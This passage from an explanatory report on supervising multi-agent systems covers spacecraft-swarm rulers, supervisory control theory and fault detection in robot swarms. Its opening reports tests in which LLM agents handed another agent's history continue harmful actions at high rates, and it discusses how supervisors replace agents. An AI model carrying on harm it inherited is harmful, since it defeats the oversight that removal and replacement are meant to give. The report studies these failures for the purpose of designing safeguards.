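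Four models received the histories in their original format. Each did harm in at most one of the 20 legitimate tasks. When asked directly to do harm, the models did so in 10 to 90 per cent of cases, and with the inherited history they did so in 40 to 95 per cent. One DeepSeek model rose from 40 per cent under direct requests to 85 per cent with the history, while one Qwen model rose only from 90 to 95 per cent because its rate was already high.

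If a supervisor removes an agent and gives its notes to a fresh copy to preserve its work, the copy is in much the same position as the agents in the test, and may continue what the removed agent was doing. Starting the copy with a blank record avoids this but loses the unfinished work.

In a smaller experiment with shortened histories, one GLM model did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where a complete action remained after the cut, and in none of the other 38. The DeepSeek model did no harm with any shortened history, but it mostly stalled or ran out of time, so this is weak evidence of good judgement. As a compromise, a supervisor might therefore keep some of the old agent's findings and delete its proposed actions, but nobody has yet tested this as a safeguard.

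The tests support the claim that agents which seldom start trouble may readily continue it, but they don't show an outbreak, because each history passed to only one recipient, once. The researchers measured neither *λ* nor *γ*, so they can't say whether *R*₀ exceeds 1 in any real system. Each model also tried each condition only once per task, and even zero harmful results in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of almost 14 per cent. The defences that Wu and colleagues recommend, including network isolation, training in resistance and quarantine, follow sensibly from the model but are untested.

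### Forbidding actions in advance

A supervisor can replace agents after something has gone wrong, but it can also forbid certain actions in certain situations. Engineers use supervisory control theory to determine when such restrictions are enough. Ramadge and Wonham began developing the theory in the early 1980s and survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*.

The theory describes a system by the sequences of events that can occur in it. For a machine, these events might be starting a job, finishing it, breaking down and returning from repair. The supervisor can prevent controllable events, which normally include starting a job, but not uncontrollable ones such as breakdowns. It observes each event and decides which controllable events to block next. In the basic theory, it can't force a machine to do anything.

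The designer also specifies which sequences are acceptable. A supervisor can enforce this set if and only if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. This means that if an uncontrollable event *u* can happen after an acceptable sequence *w*, then *w* followed by *u* must also be acceptable. Where this condition fails, the supervisor has to intervene earlier, at the last point where it can still block an event.

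A supervisor that blocked everything would often be safe but useless, so engineers look for the least restrictive supervisor, which allows as much as possible without risking a violation. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) recounts the theory's central result, that there is a single best answer. If supervisors can enforce each of two sets of sequences, a supervisor can also enforce the two sets combined, so combining all the enforceable sets within the specification gives the largest enforceable set.

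Ramadge and Wonham give the example of two users sharing one resource. Each can be idle, requesting or using, which makes nine combinations. If the aim is to prevent both from using the resource at once, only one combination is unacceptable. The supervisor can allow all requests and only stop one user from starting while the other is using the resource.

The same approach would prevent the jam at the doorway if the supervisor could hold one agent back until the other had passed. A supervisor can therefore prevent some interaction failures if it models the agents together and can restrict their actions.

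### Managers who see only the outline

Models of many agents together are difficult to work with because they are so large. Ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, combined states, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Using a separate supervisor for each rule keeps each calculation small, but Wonham and colleagues call such supervisors "myopic" because each operates without information about how its decisions affect the others. Together they can bring the system to a standstill, and coordinating them can require as much computation as the original problem.

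A hierarchy can also save work by giving a manager a simplified model. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018), in *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, worked out conditions under which the simplification loses nothing. In their example, an agent must take an express parcel from a warehouse to a café without delay. One route passes through a place where bad weather or roadworks can delay the agent. The supervisor can't prevent either, so it has to forbid the road leading there. It still lets the agent choose between two roads on the last stretch of the safe route.

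The manager can make this decision without the full road map, using a model that contains only major routes, delivery and a general event called "delay". The manager rules out the risky route, and a lower-level calculation then works out the permitted roads one step at a time. Banihashemi and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the result allows exactly the same behaviour as the least restrictive supervisor calculated from the detailed model, usually with much less searching.

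One assumption is that whatever the agent does in detail corresponds to some sequence of actions in the manager's model. Another is that the supervisor can control the same things at both levels. Suppose a manager allows delivery by the north gate and forbids delivery by the south gate. Both deliveries begin with a drive to a junction, where a guard decides which gate the cart must use. In the manager's model, the two deliveries are separate actions, both controllable. But the supervisor can only allow the drive to the junction, and with it both gates, or forbid both, so nobody below the manager can carry out the order.

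Adding detail to the manager's model can fix this, but Wonham and colleagues warn that the enlarged model may be bigger than the detailed one. They note that a manager's instructions can also restrict the system more than intended because the simplified model left something out.

The basic version of the hierarchical result also assumes complete information about the situation. Banihashemi and colleagues relax this assumption for cases where one supervision plan suits every situation the manager thinks possible. More generally, when a supervisor can't observe some events, there may no longer be a single least restrictive way to supervise, because the supervisor can't always tell which of two situations it is in and has to allow for both.

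Any guarantee from this theory therefore holds for a model. The model must include every relevant event and classify it correctly. The supervisor must see enough to know when to act, its blocks must work every time, and it must not break down itself. The guarantee still holds if a breakdown occurs that the designer included as an uncontrollable event, but it doesn't cover breakdowns that nobody thought of.

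Engineers can often write a useful list of events for robots and factory machines. This is harder for LLM agents because, as Bisconti and colleagues point out, they often communicate in free-form language whose meaning can shift as it passes between them. A designer could still apply the theory to actions that agents take through software, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, because an ordinary program can recognise and block them. Specifying which messages should count as the start of a harmful plan would be much harder.

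## NASA's design for a spacecraft swarm led by rulers

Supervisory control theory works best when engineers can list every event that matters. In the early 2000s, engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and their collaborators began designing supervision for spacecraft in the asteroid belt, where nobody could list all such events. Their concept, the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS), called for about 1,000 spacecraft, each weighing about a kilogram, to explore the belt with very little help from Earth. Some of the craft, called rulers, would direct the others and deal with their failures.

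### The swarm and its roles

A transport ship would assemble the craft on the way from Earth and release them towards the asteroid belt. Each craft would steer with a solar sail, which uses the pressure of sunlight. Each would be too small to carry more than one scientific instrument, so studying an asteroid properly would take a team of them.

About 80 per cent of the craft would be workers, each with an instrument such as a magnetometer or an X-ray spectrometer. Rulers would decide which asteroids deserved study and assign workers to them. Messengers would relay data and instructions among the workers, the rulers and Earth.

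A typical job would begin when a worker measured a passing asteroid and a messenger relayed the result to a ruler. If the asteroid appeared to match the ruler's target type, the ruler would send an imaging craft to determine its position and make a rough model, which later spacecraft could use to steer. Workers with other instruments would then join the imaging craft. When they had finished, the team would break up and its members would join new teams.

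In *Next Generation System and Software Architectures*, Sterritt, Rouff and colleagues expected that 60 to 70 per cent of the craft would not survive the mission, because craft that manoeuvre only by sail are likely to hit asteroids or one another.

The swarm would have had few workers to spare. In *Developing Software for NASA Missions in the New Millennia*, Truszkowski, Hinchey and colleagues wanted it to study thousands of asteroids a year, spending about a month at each with a full set of instruments. Even at 2,000 a year, the swarm would be studying about 167 asteroids at any one time, with fewer than five of its 800 workers at each, and one of the planned teams needs five different instruments. If two-thirds of the workers were lost, there would be fewer than two per asteroid. This rough calculation leaves out replacements, but it suggests that rulers would have spent much of their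 time reassigning craft.

### Why supervision had to be on board

Sending a radio message to the asteroid belt and getting a reply would take more than 40 minutes. Two craft on a collision course would probably collide before an operator on Earth could learn of the problem and send a correction. The links to Earth would also carry little data, and paying people to watch 1,000 spacecraft for years would be expensive.

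On NASA's earlier Deep Space 1 probe, engineers moved health monitoring from mission control to the spacecraft, which then sent detailed data only when something was wrong. Sterritt and colleagues report that operators lost their feel for how the healthy craft behaved and no longer had the data to run simulations. Engineers responded by having the probe also send summaries of its sensor readings. The upper levels of any hierarchy face a similar problem, because a supervisor that receives only alarms has little basis for judging what is normal.

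Goddard had also built LOGOS, a prototype in which software agents did the work of ground controllers. *Autonomous and Autonomic Systems*, by Truszkowski, Hinchey and colleagues, describes it as a community of ten agents. One looked up each spacecraft fault in a store of known faults and remedies. If it found no remedy that worked, another agent paged a human analyst, and the first agent saved the analyst's solution for next time. A ruler in the asteroid belt could also ask for human help, but would have to manage without it for at least 40 minutes.

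### Following one failure

Vassev and Hinchey (2021), in *Prototyping Self-Healing Behavior for NASA Swarm-Based Systems with ASSL*, set out what should happen if a worker carrying a magnetometer hits a small rock. "Self-healing" means that a system recovers from damage or error without outside help. ASSL, the Autonomic System Specification Language, lets an engineer specify events and the actions that should follow them, and a tool generates program code from these rules.

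In normal operation, the worker sends its ruler a "heartbeat", a short message containing the word "alive", every 60 seconds. The ruler checks for a heartbeat every 90 seconds, so it can learn of a failure from a missing heartbeat. After a collision, the worker also tests its instrument and reports any damage to the ruler.

A worker that stops transmitting may have been destroyed or may only have a broken radio. Truszkowski and colleagues accept that the swarm may have to treat both cases as a loss and give the job to another craft. That is sensible when a team can't wait, but it could leave a working craft near the asteroid without direction.

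The ruler next checks whether the team still has enough workers. If it doesn't, the ruler requests a replacement from another ruler. If none is available, the ruler contacts Earth. Other versions include a store of spare craft in orbit nearby, or a factory ship that builds new ones when the swarm runs short of an instrument.

If the damaged worker can still communicate, the ruler can make it a messenger. The team still needs a magnetometer, so it must get either a craft that already carries one or a new craft. Once the replacement arrives, the team has to adjust its orbits and division of work.

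Corrupted software is easier to repair. A craft that detects damage to its own code can ask a teammate for a clean copy, which works well if radiation has damaged one craft's memory. A copy can't fix a common-cause failure, such as a mistake in the original program that every craft shares.

All these remedies deal with faulty members. The ruler would guard against interaction failures mainly through planning. Two workers can each follow a sound course and still collide, so the ruler would plan their movements together to keep the risk of collision acceptably low. This covers only the ruler's own team, so rulers of different teams would also need to share plans.

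### What the self-healing tests covered

Vassev and Hinchey wrote 293 lines of ASSL, from which their tool generated 8,159 lines of Java. The generated program was a skeleton with some empty parts, and they ran it with one worker and one ruler without adding anything by hand.

In the first test, nothing went wrong and the heartbeats arrived as expected. In the second, the worker sent a heartbeat after 60 seconds and had a simulated collision 15 seconds later, which broke its instrument. When the ruler checked at 90 seconds, it read the heartbeat from before the collision and recorded the instrument as working. It then read the damage report and corrected the record. The mistake did no harm, but it shows how a supervisor can reach a wrong conclusion from a message that was true when the worker sent it.

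The log for this test ends with a message that the ruler has reorganised the team. However, the published specification gives no procedure for reorganising a team and only names the events that announce success or failure. The test therefore showed that a damage report triggers the right sequence of signals, but it did not demonstrate a repair.

In the third test, the collision happened before the first heartbeat and prevented the worker from sending messages. The ruler detected the missing message at 90 seconds, and the program reported a lost spacecraft to Earth. The program skipped the intermediate steps of the written scenario because the specification doesn't include counting the remaining workers or sending a request to another ruler.

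The difference between the two time intervals could cause another problem. In three minutes a worker sends three heartbeats and the ruler makes two checks. If each check reads one message and the rest wait in a queue, ten unread heartbeats will have built up after half an hour. A worker that died at that point would look healthy for another 15 minutes. The published logs cover only the first few minutes, which is too short to show whether this happens. Adding the time to each heartbeat and having the ruler ignore old ones would prevent it.

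Vassev and Hinchey acknowledge other gaps in their model. It doesn't test a worker's navigation, communications or computer, and it can't detect when an instrument is working badly but hasn't failed. It also doesn't cover recovery from mistakes, such as a craft drifting out of position.

### If the ruler itself is lost

Sterritt and colleagues propose that another craft, possibly a worker, take over when a ruler fails. A worker can become a ruler because the job depends mainly on software, but a software update can't give a craft an instrument it lacks, such as an X-ray spectrometer.

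The difficult parts of replacing a ruler are noticing its loss and agreeing on a successor. In the ASSL specification, a ruler checks itself after a collision, but workers have no rule for checking their ruler, so no spacecraft in that model would report the loss if the ruler vanished completely.

When a ruler stops transmitting, its team needs a way to choose one successor, for example by giving every craft a rank in advance. If the rule only told each worker to take over, ten workers might notice the silence at once and all become rulers. The team also needs a way to preserve what the old ruler knew, because the designers expected rulers to get better at picking asteroids with experience.

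A ruler that keeps running but makes poor decisions is harder to deal with than one that has stopped sending signals. It would still send a normal heartbeat signal while directing workers to worthless asteroids or accepting too high a risk of collision. Someone would have to compare its decisions with their results, which takes much more work than checking for a signal. Later researchers tested leader replacement on physical robots, but the ASSL tests never removed or corrupted a ruler.

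### Members that sacrifice themselves

Some of the ANTS researchers also looked at making members responsible for removing themselves. Hinchey and Vassev's 2012 patent, *Method of improving system performance and survivability through changing function*, describes a system in which a craft gives up its role, or its existence, for the good of the swarm. They took the idea from bees, which die after stinging to defend a hive, and from soldier termites that block a tunnel with their bodies.

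A craft could make a non-fatal sacrifice by switching off its instrument, giving up some of its power, becoming a messenger or coordinator, or shielding other craft. In the most drastic version, it would shut down for good or steer into an asteroid. The triggers include operating incorrectly, being likely to jeopardise the main objective, and failing to repair, protect or reconfigure itself.

Self-removal is quick because the craft doesn't have to wait for a ruler to detect the problem. But it relies on a craft that may be damaged to assess its own condition. A broken sensor could cause an otherwise healthy craft to destroy itself, or prevent a dangerous one from detecting its own fault.

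Identical rules can also cause problems. In one of the patent's examples, a craft may sacrifice itself when its risk of colliding with another exceeds a threshold. Two identical craft on a collision course would calculate much the same risk. If both then shut down or destroyed themselves, the swarm would lose both, and if they only shut down, they might still collide. A tie-breaking rule would help, as it would in choosing a new ruler.

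The patent also describes research at the University of Cambridge on computer networks in which a node can shut down a neighbour it classifies as malicious, but must shut itself down too. This discourages false accusations by nodes designed to preserve themselves. It would not deter an attacker who had taken over a node, although each captured node could remove only one neighbour.

### Members that need permission to keep running

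In a related design, which Sterritt and Hinchey had earlier proposed in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* (2005), a software agent would destroy itself by default unless it kept receiving a "stay alive" signal. The signal would confirm that the agent was still in the right context and behaving correctly. Cells in the human body similarly die unless they keep receiving chemical signals to stay alive, a process biologists call apoptosis.

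A craft that has lost contact with its ruler can't receive a stop command, but it will still stop because it no longer receives permission to continue. The disadvantage is that lost messages can also kill healthy craft.

Suppose each of 1,000 craft needs permission every hour to keep running and has a 1 per cent chance of missing each message. If a craft shuts down after one missed message, the swarm will lose about ten healthy craft an hour. Requiring three missed messages in a row cuts the loss to about one every six weeks, but gives a faulty craft up to three hours to do damage. The six-week figure assumes that messages go missing independently. A solar storm that blocked the radio for three hours could shut down the whole swarm, and so could the loss of the ruler that gives permission.

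In Hinchey and Vassev's summary of the earlier proposal, self-destruction is a last resort to prevent further damage from timing errors or undesirable emergent behaviour. Emergent behaviour isn't among the triggers listed in the self-sacrifice patent, although "jeopardising the main objective" might be broad enough to include it.

If the issuer of permissions monitors the group as a whole, it could stop a failure caused by interactions between members by withholding permission from all of them. It could do this when the group's combined behaviour looks wrong, even without knowing the cause, which is an advantage over replacing members one at a time. However, halting everyone also stops the team's work, and the harm is likely to return if the members restart with the same rules.

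### Why simulation was not enough

The designers wanted to know before launch what the swarm might do. Hinchey, Sterritt and colleagues wrote in *Swarm-Based Space Exploration* that a suitable method would have to predict both how each of 1,000 agents would behave and how they would behave together as a swarm. They expected ordinary testing to take too much work to be practical. The craft would also learn during the mission, so tests before launch would cover only their starting behaviour.

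*Verification of NASA Emergent Systems* (Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues, 2004) surveys formal methods for verifying swarms. A formal method describes a system mathematically so that engineers can prove statements about it, such as that it can never enter a certain state. Rouff and colleagues held that simulation, which runs a model and records what happens, can't verify a swarm on its own, because harmful behaviour may be possible without appearing in any of the runs.

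They were especially concerned about race conditions, errors that occur only when messages arrive in a particular order or at a particular moment. The stale heartbeat in the ASSL test is a mild example. If a harmful sequence occurs in one run out of 10,000, a set of 1,000 simulations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Checking every possible sequence is impractical because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of craft.

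This is a sound argument against treating simulations that show no problems as proof. Simulation is still useful, since a single bad run is enough to reveal a problem. And a formal proof, like the guarantees of supervisory control theory, covers only the events in its model.

Rouff and colleagues found that researchers had used several formal methods to describe swarms, but only two to analyse their emergent behaviour. One was WSCCS (Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems), which biologists and computer scientists had applied to social insects. The other was artificial physics, which treats the interactions between agents like physical forces, though a companion paper appears to name X-Machines instead. Rouff and colleagues then tried four methods on parts of the ANTS design, leaving out artificial physics because it was at an early stage.

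| Method | What it did well on ANTS | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) | Describing messages between craft and finding race conditions | Any means of evaluating emergent behaviour |
| WSCCS | Predicting choices from the probabilities and priorities of actions | A memory for the mission's changing goals |
| X-Machines | Keeping track of goals and other stored information | Strong tools for predicting behaviour |
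| Unity Logic | Simple reasoning about a craft's states | The ability to express abstract matters such as mission goals easily |

No single formal method was sufficient, so the researchers suggested combining the memory of X-Machines with the probabilities and priorities of WSCCS, and began work on a blended method.

The companion paper, *Verification of Emergent Behaviors in Swarm-based Systems* by Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues, contains samples of all four. In the CSP version each spacecraft has its own goals, and the combined result "should equal the goals of the mission". Writing down the individual goals does not guarantee this, and Altmann and colleagues later studied what happens when the combined result and the mission's goals differ.

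The WSCCS sample, the most ambitious, gives a ruler three states (communicating, reasoning and processing) and 14 possible actions. Two rulers have 3² = 9 combined states and 14² = 196 combined actions, while ten have 59,049 states and about 289 billion actions. The researchers multiplied the weights of the individual actions and concluded that a group of rulers would communicate and reason much more often than it processed data.

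This result is modest because, in the calculation, no ruler's choice affects any other ruler's preferences, so the group's tendency is just the individual tendency repeated. The threshold cascade and the jammed doorway both depend on such influence. The model also gives erroneous messages a lower priority than correct ones, so it predicts that the swarm won't send any. A real ruler with a damaged radio would not follow that order of priority.

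### Proofs for swarms of any size

Later researchers found a way, for some kinds of swarm, to avoid the exponential growth in combinations that seems to rule out proofs about 1,000 craft. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a procedure for deciding whether a swarm has a given emergent property without fixing the number of members in advance. The paper demonstrates the procedure on an algorithm that lets moving robots stay together as one group using only local communication.

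A small example shows the general idea behind many such methods. Suppose each craft in a swarm of a thousand identical craft is searching, measuring or reporting. The swarm then has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combined states. If the craft are interchangeable, it may be enough to record, for each activity, whether any craft is doing it. That leaves seven possibilities (searching only, searching and measuring, and so on), whether the swarm has ten members or a million.

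If the simplified model includes every move that a real swarm could make, and a dangerous combination never occurs in the model, then that combination can't occur in a swarm of any size. However, the model can't distinguish one craft measuring from 500. It could help to prove that no craft ever reports while another is measuring, but proving that at most three craft measure at once would require a model that tracks how many are measuring.

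Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no procedure can settle every question of this kind for every family of programs. Researchers therefore restrict the members and how they can interact. Typically, each member is a copy of one of a few templates, has a limited number of internal states and follows known rules. A flock of simple robots might nearly fit these restrictions. ANTS craft that learned from experience would gradually stop matching their templates, and LLM agents are even harder to describe with a short list of states and rules.

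Within these limits, the proofs can rule out a kind of failure that a ruler's health checks miss, in which every member follows its rules but the swarm still fails because of how the members interact. The proofs assume that members follow their rules, so the basic guarantee ends when one breaks them, which is when a ruler becomes useful. An engineer might therefore want both the proofs and a ruler, with the ruler's powers to promote and replace members included in the model.

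Later work also relaxed the assumption that members never fail. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, showed how to calculate the largest share of faulty members that a swarm can contain and still meet its specification. A supervisor could use this figure to work out how quickly it needs to replace members. But the figure holds only for the kinds of fault in the model, so the engineer still has to specify in advance how a faulty member might behave.

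### What a mission that never flew can show

ANTS never flew, as far as the published record shows. Truszkowski and colleagues once gave a launch window of 2020 to 2030 and said that NASA then had no truly autonomous missions. In 2021 Vassev and Hinchey still called ANTS a concept mission and planned a first experimental prototype as future work. The prototype would have been software for tests under simulated conditions. Their article largely repeats earlier results. *ASSL Specification and Code Generation of Self-Healing Behavior for NASA Swarm-Based Systems* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2009) had reported the same three tests and the same plan for a prototype.

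The design study is still useful evidence about what supervision requires. It identifies tasks that a general proposal for "manager agents" could easily overlook, such as keeping spares with the right equipment, deciding when to treat a silent craft as dead, and fitting a new craft into a team. Writing the rules in a precise language also made it possible to find specific mistakes with little effort. The stale heartbeat, for example, appeared in a test with two simulated craft, so finding it didn't require building a swarm of a thousand.

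Nobody measured how often a ruler would abandon a healthy worker, how well a promoted worker would lead, or how many teams would recover after losing half their members. The loss of 60 to 70 per cent of the craft is a planning estimate, and bad decisions by the rulers might have increased it.

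## Experiments with robot swarms that contain faulty robots

ANTS never flew, but other researchers have built small swarms and deliberately broken some of the robots. Much of this work began with doubts about the common claim that swarms tolerate faults because any robot can replace one that fails. The claim holds fairly well for robots that stop working completely, but much less well for robots that still partly work.

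### Dead robots and half-broken robots

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examined the claim for a swarm designed to find a beacon and surround it, as robot boats might surround an oil spill. Each robot keeps broadcasting a short-range radio message with its own identity and those of its neighbours. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, and too few of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost one, it turns round to avoid leaving the swarm. Robots that can see the beacon turn back more readily than the rest, and this difference moves the swarm towards the beacon.

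Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults, from a failed beacon sensor to a complete loss of power, and worked out how each would affect five collective behaviours, such as staying together. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. In all six serious cases, a robot could no longer travel but was still transmitting. Healthy robots drive round a robot with no power as they would any obstacle, but they go on treating one that still transmits as a member of the swarm and turn back when they begin to lose touch with it, so it can hold the entire swarm in place.

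This work was mostly theoretical and covered faults in only a small share of the robots. Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* later tested fault tolerance with ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled laboratory robots. The robots used infrared signals instead of radio. Each robot turned towards its estimate of the swarm's centre after going 2.5 seconds without having to avoid another. Robots in view of the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours, which moved the swarm towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. This movement was emergent, since no single robot could sense the beacon's direction, and it required at least five working robots.

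The researchers measured how long the swarm took to get clear of its broken robots, running each case ten times. In a "half-broken" robot, the motors had failed but the infrared signals still worked.

| Robots that failed | Mean time to get clear (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None (estimated baseline) | 328 | 174 |
| One dead | 387 | 132 |
| Two dead | 453 | 172 |
| One half-broken | 879 | 417 |
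| Two half-broken | 1,279 | not given |

One completely failed robot delayed the swarm by less than the ordinary variation between runs, while one partly failed robot delayed it more than twice as long as a completely failed one. With two partly failed robots, the swarm did not reach the beacon in four of the ten runs. In the other six, it left behind up to three healthy robots, which stayed with the partly failed ones.

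In the four failed runs, the eight healthy robots followed their program by staying near the group, which included two robots that would never move. The failure is hard to classify as either a faulty-member failure or an interaction failure, because two faults started it but the correct behaviour of the other robots sustained it. A supervisor looking for robots that made no progress would have flagged all ten.

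The table also suggests switching the half-broken robot off. It would then behave like a dead robot, and on these figures the delay would fall from 879 seconds to about 387. Something would have to recognise the fault first, and Bjerknes and Winfield didn't test the idea, but the lower delay is a practical argument for the self-shutdown that some of the ANTS researchers proposed.

### Larger swarms can be less reliable

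Adding robots seems an obvious way to make a swarm more reliable. Winfield and Nembrini wrote down a simple model in which it often isn't. Let *a* be the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and *d* the chance that it dies outright. The reliability of a swarm of *N* robots is then

*R* = (1 − *a*)^*N* − *d*^*N*.

The first term is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, and it shrinks as the swarm grows. The second is the chance that every robot dies, and it soon becomes negligible. With *a* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.1, reliability is highest at between three and four robots and is only about 0.9 for a swarm of 100. Winfield and Nembrini attached a "health warning" to this result. The model treats a single anchor as fatal, whereas the ten e-pucks always escaped from one.

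Bjerknes and Winfield therefore built a model that includes the time a swarm takes to escape a broken robot. The swarm has to travel about half its own diameter to leave the robot behind. In a swarm of this kind with *N* robots, the diameter grows as √*N* and the speed falls as 1/√*N*, so the escape time is proportional to *N*. Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape, so the model uses 87.9 seconds per robot.

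The model then assumes that the swarm can cope as long as no more than a tenth of its robots have failed, and that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing. Ten robots need about 15 minutes to escape, during which an average of 0.3 fail, and the swarm can tolerate one failure. Forty robots need nearly an hour, during which an average of 4.6 fail, but the swarm can tolerate only four. The number of failures during an escape grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail and takes longer to escape, while the number of failures it can tolerate grows only in proportion to its size.

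If robots last eight hours, reliability in this model is about 0.9 for a swarm of 20 and 0.5 for a swarm of 40. If they last 24 hours, a swarm of about 70 has a reliability of 0.9.

These exact figures deserve little weight. The one-tenth limit comes from experiments with ten robots, and a larger swarm may pull harder against an anchor. The eight-hour figure comes from a study of 13 robots of other makes, and the model assumes every failure leaves a robot half-broken. The general argument is more convincing, at least for swarms that have to move together. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish this kind of task from parallel work, in which any robot could finish the job alone and the others only speed it up. A broken robot is much less likely to hold the others back in parallel work.

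They concluded that even swarms of fewer than 100 robots need some active way of dealing with faulty members, comparable to an immune response.

### Robots that check their neighbours

*From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, by Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, describes an early method modelled on fireflies. Robots flash their lights and synchronise with their neighbours, so a robot that stops flashing is easy to detect. This method detects robots that have stopped working entirely, but it can miss a robot with broken wheels that still flashes in time.

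In *To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological*, Tarapore, Lima and colleagues looked for a method that would also detect partial faults, without anyone having to define normal behaviour in advance. Each robot watches its ten nearest neighbours and reduces each one's behaviour to six yes-or-no answers, mostly covering the last 45 seconds. The answers record, for example, whether the neighbour has usually had another robot within 30 centimetres, whether it has travelled more than a minimal distance, and whether it has turned sharply with no other robot nearby. The observing robot then counts how many neighbours show each pattern of six answers.

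The robot then runs a small simulation of an immune system. For each pattern there are virtual "effector" cells, which promote an attack, and "regulatory" cells, which suppress the effector cells. If a pattern is common, regulatory cells come to dominate and the robot accepts the pattern as normal. If it is rare, effector cells dominate and the robot classifies the neighbour as abnormal. The robot still accepts a rare pattern if it differs in only one answer from a pattern that at least two neighbours show. This protects healthy robots in a slightly unusual position.

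In the main tests, 19 of 20 simulated robots gathered, spread out, flocked or followed a moving landmark. The remaining robot drove in a straight line, wandered at random, circled or stopped, to imitate faults in sensors, software, motors or the battery. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations of group behaviour and fault 20 times.

Detection worked well in most combinations but poorly in three. When the other robots were spreading out, they classified a randomly wandering robot as abnormal only about 2 per cent of the time, because they moved away whenever it approached and so kept the usual spacing. A robot circling on the spot was sometimes in the middle of a cluster and looked like part of it. A robot driving in a straight line often went undetected because the others formed a flock around it.

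Tarapore and colleagues argue that faults which blend in like this are often tolerable. That seems fair for the wandering robot, but less so for the flock, which would travel wherever a robot with failed sensors happened to be heading.

False alarms depended heavily on how quickly the robots acted. In swarms with no faults, robots judged their neighbours correctly at least 98 per cent of the time on average. But they made a new judgement ten times a second, so a 25-minute run still produced a median of 15 false alarms. Waiting until a neighbour had looked abnormal for ten consecutive seconds cut the median to 0.5. Waiting also slowed detection. When one robot began spreading out while the rest were gathering, the median delay rose from about 12 seconds to 27, and in three of 20 runs the others never detected it.

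The method performed about as well in swarms of up to 100 robots as in smaller ones, except that large clusters more often hid a circling robot.

### When the whole group changes

In the most informative tests for a supervisor, Tarapore and colleagues made all 20 robots change behaviour together. The robots gathered, switched to another behaviour, and then gathered again. In one version, they stopped moving between gatherings. One stopped robot among 19 moving ones had counted as a fault, but when all 20 stopped, they accepted each other as normal about as reliably as before.

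The researchers intended this because a swarm that learns as it works will change its behaviour, and a detector with a fixed definition of normal behaviour would then flag every robot. But like any comparison with the average, the method cannot detect a common-cause failure, such as a bad software update that freezes every robot.

Two robots with the same fault could escape detection if the same observer can see both, because the settings allow a robot to accept any pattern that more than one of its neighbours shows. The fault tests had only one faulty robot at a time, so they don't show how often this would happen. Two half-broken robots were also enough to make the e-pucks fail in four runs out of ten. If most of the swarm shared a fault, the rule implies that a lone healthy robot's neighbours would identify it as faulty, and a supervisor that relied on their classification would remove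 it.

Comparing a robot with its own specification avoids part of this problem. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes a method by Millard in which the observer simulates what a robot should be doing and compares that with what it does. In principle this could detect worn motors in every robot at once. It couldn't reveal a mistake in the shared program, because the simulation would contain the same mistake.

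Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, tested the immune method in a more realistic simulation of 20 e-pucks, whose sensors were noisy and reached only one metre. The robots pooled their observations, and the swarm decided whether a robot was normal or abnormal by a vote among its neighbours. Voting helps when one robot observes a neighbour poorly, but not when all the observers miss the same thing. The paper reports timely detection and few false alarms, including in a foraging task where robots do different things at different times.

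One of the six answers in this version depends partly on the observed robot's report of how sharply it is turning. The observer combines this report with the distance it sees the robot travel, so a robot that is stuck with its wheels spinning isn't mistaken for one that is moving and turning. This is a small example of how a supervisor can use a member's report without relying on it entirely.

These two immune-inspired studies concentrate on detection. Bjerknes and Winfield report that in the firefly work, healthy robots could also grip a failed robot and remove it. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis* notes that swarm research typically examines only one of detection, diagnosis and recovery in detail, although each depends on the others. *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* (2025) returned to the immune analogy with a model of antibody populations and aimed to diagnose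 faults as well as detect them.

### Replacing the robot in charge

Experiments on hierarchies have gone further with recovery from faults. Mathews, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *Mergeable nervous systems for robots*, built robots that grip one another to form a single larger robot. One unit, the "brain", makes decisions for the whole body. The others form a tree beneath it, and each stores the arrangement of the units below it. Each unit combines the sensor information it receives and sends it up the tree, while commands pass down.

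The brain also sends regular heartbeats down the tree, and each unit acknowledges them. A unit treats the one above it as failed if heartbeats stop arriving, and the one below it as failed if it gets no acknowledgement. The ANTS model lacked the check on the unit above. The timing is staggered so that when a unit fails, the units directly below it can take over and start sending heartbeats before those further down react.

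Mathews and colleagues demonstrated self-repair with eight robotic units joined in a Y shape. They made the brain unit fail, and the three units attached to it let go. Each became the brain of its own smaller robot, and the three robots merged under one brain into a shape close to the original. The researchers then made an ordinary unit fail. The rest of the body detached the part that contained it and recruited two new units to restore the shape.

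This demonstration shows that the procedure can work on real machines, but not how often it succeeds, and the researchers had designed the robots' rules for that particular shape. The heartbeats also detect only total failure. Each unit must detect its own partial faults, so a brain's bad decisions could go unnoticed, as a ruler's could in ANTS.

Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, extended the idea to robots that aren't physically joined. They tested their system, SoNS, with small drones and e-pucks. Every robot starts as the brain of a group of one, with a map of its target formation. When two groups meet, each tries to recruit the other, and they merge under one brain. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes its place and continues with the same formation and goals.

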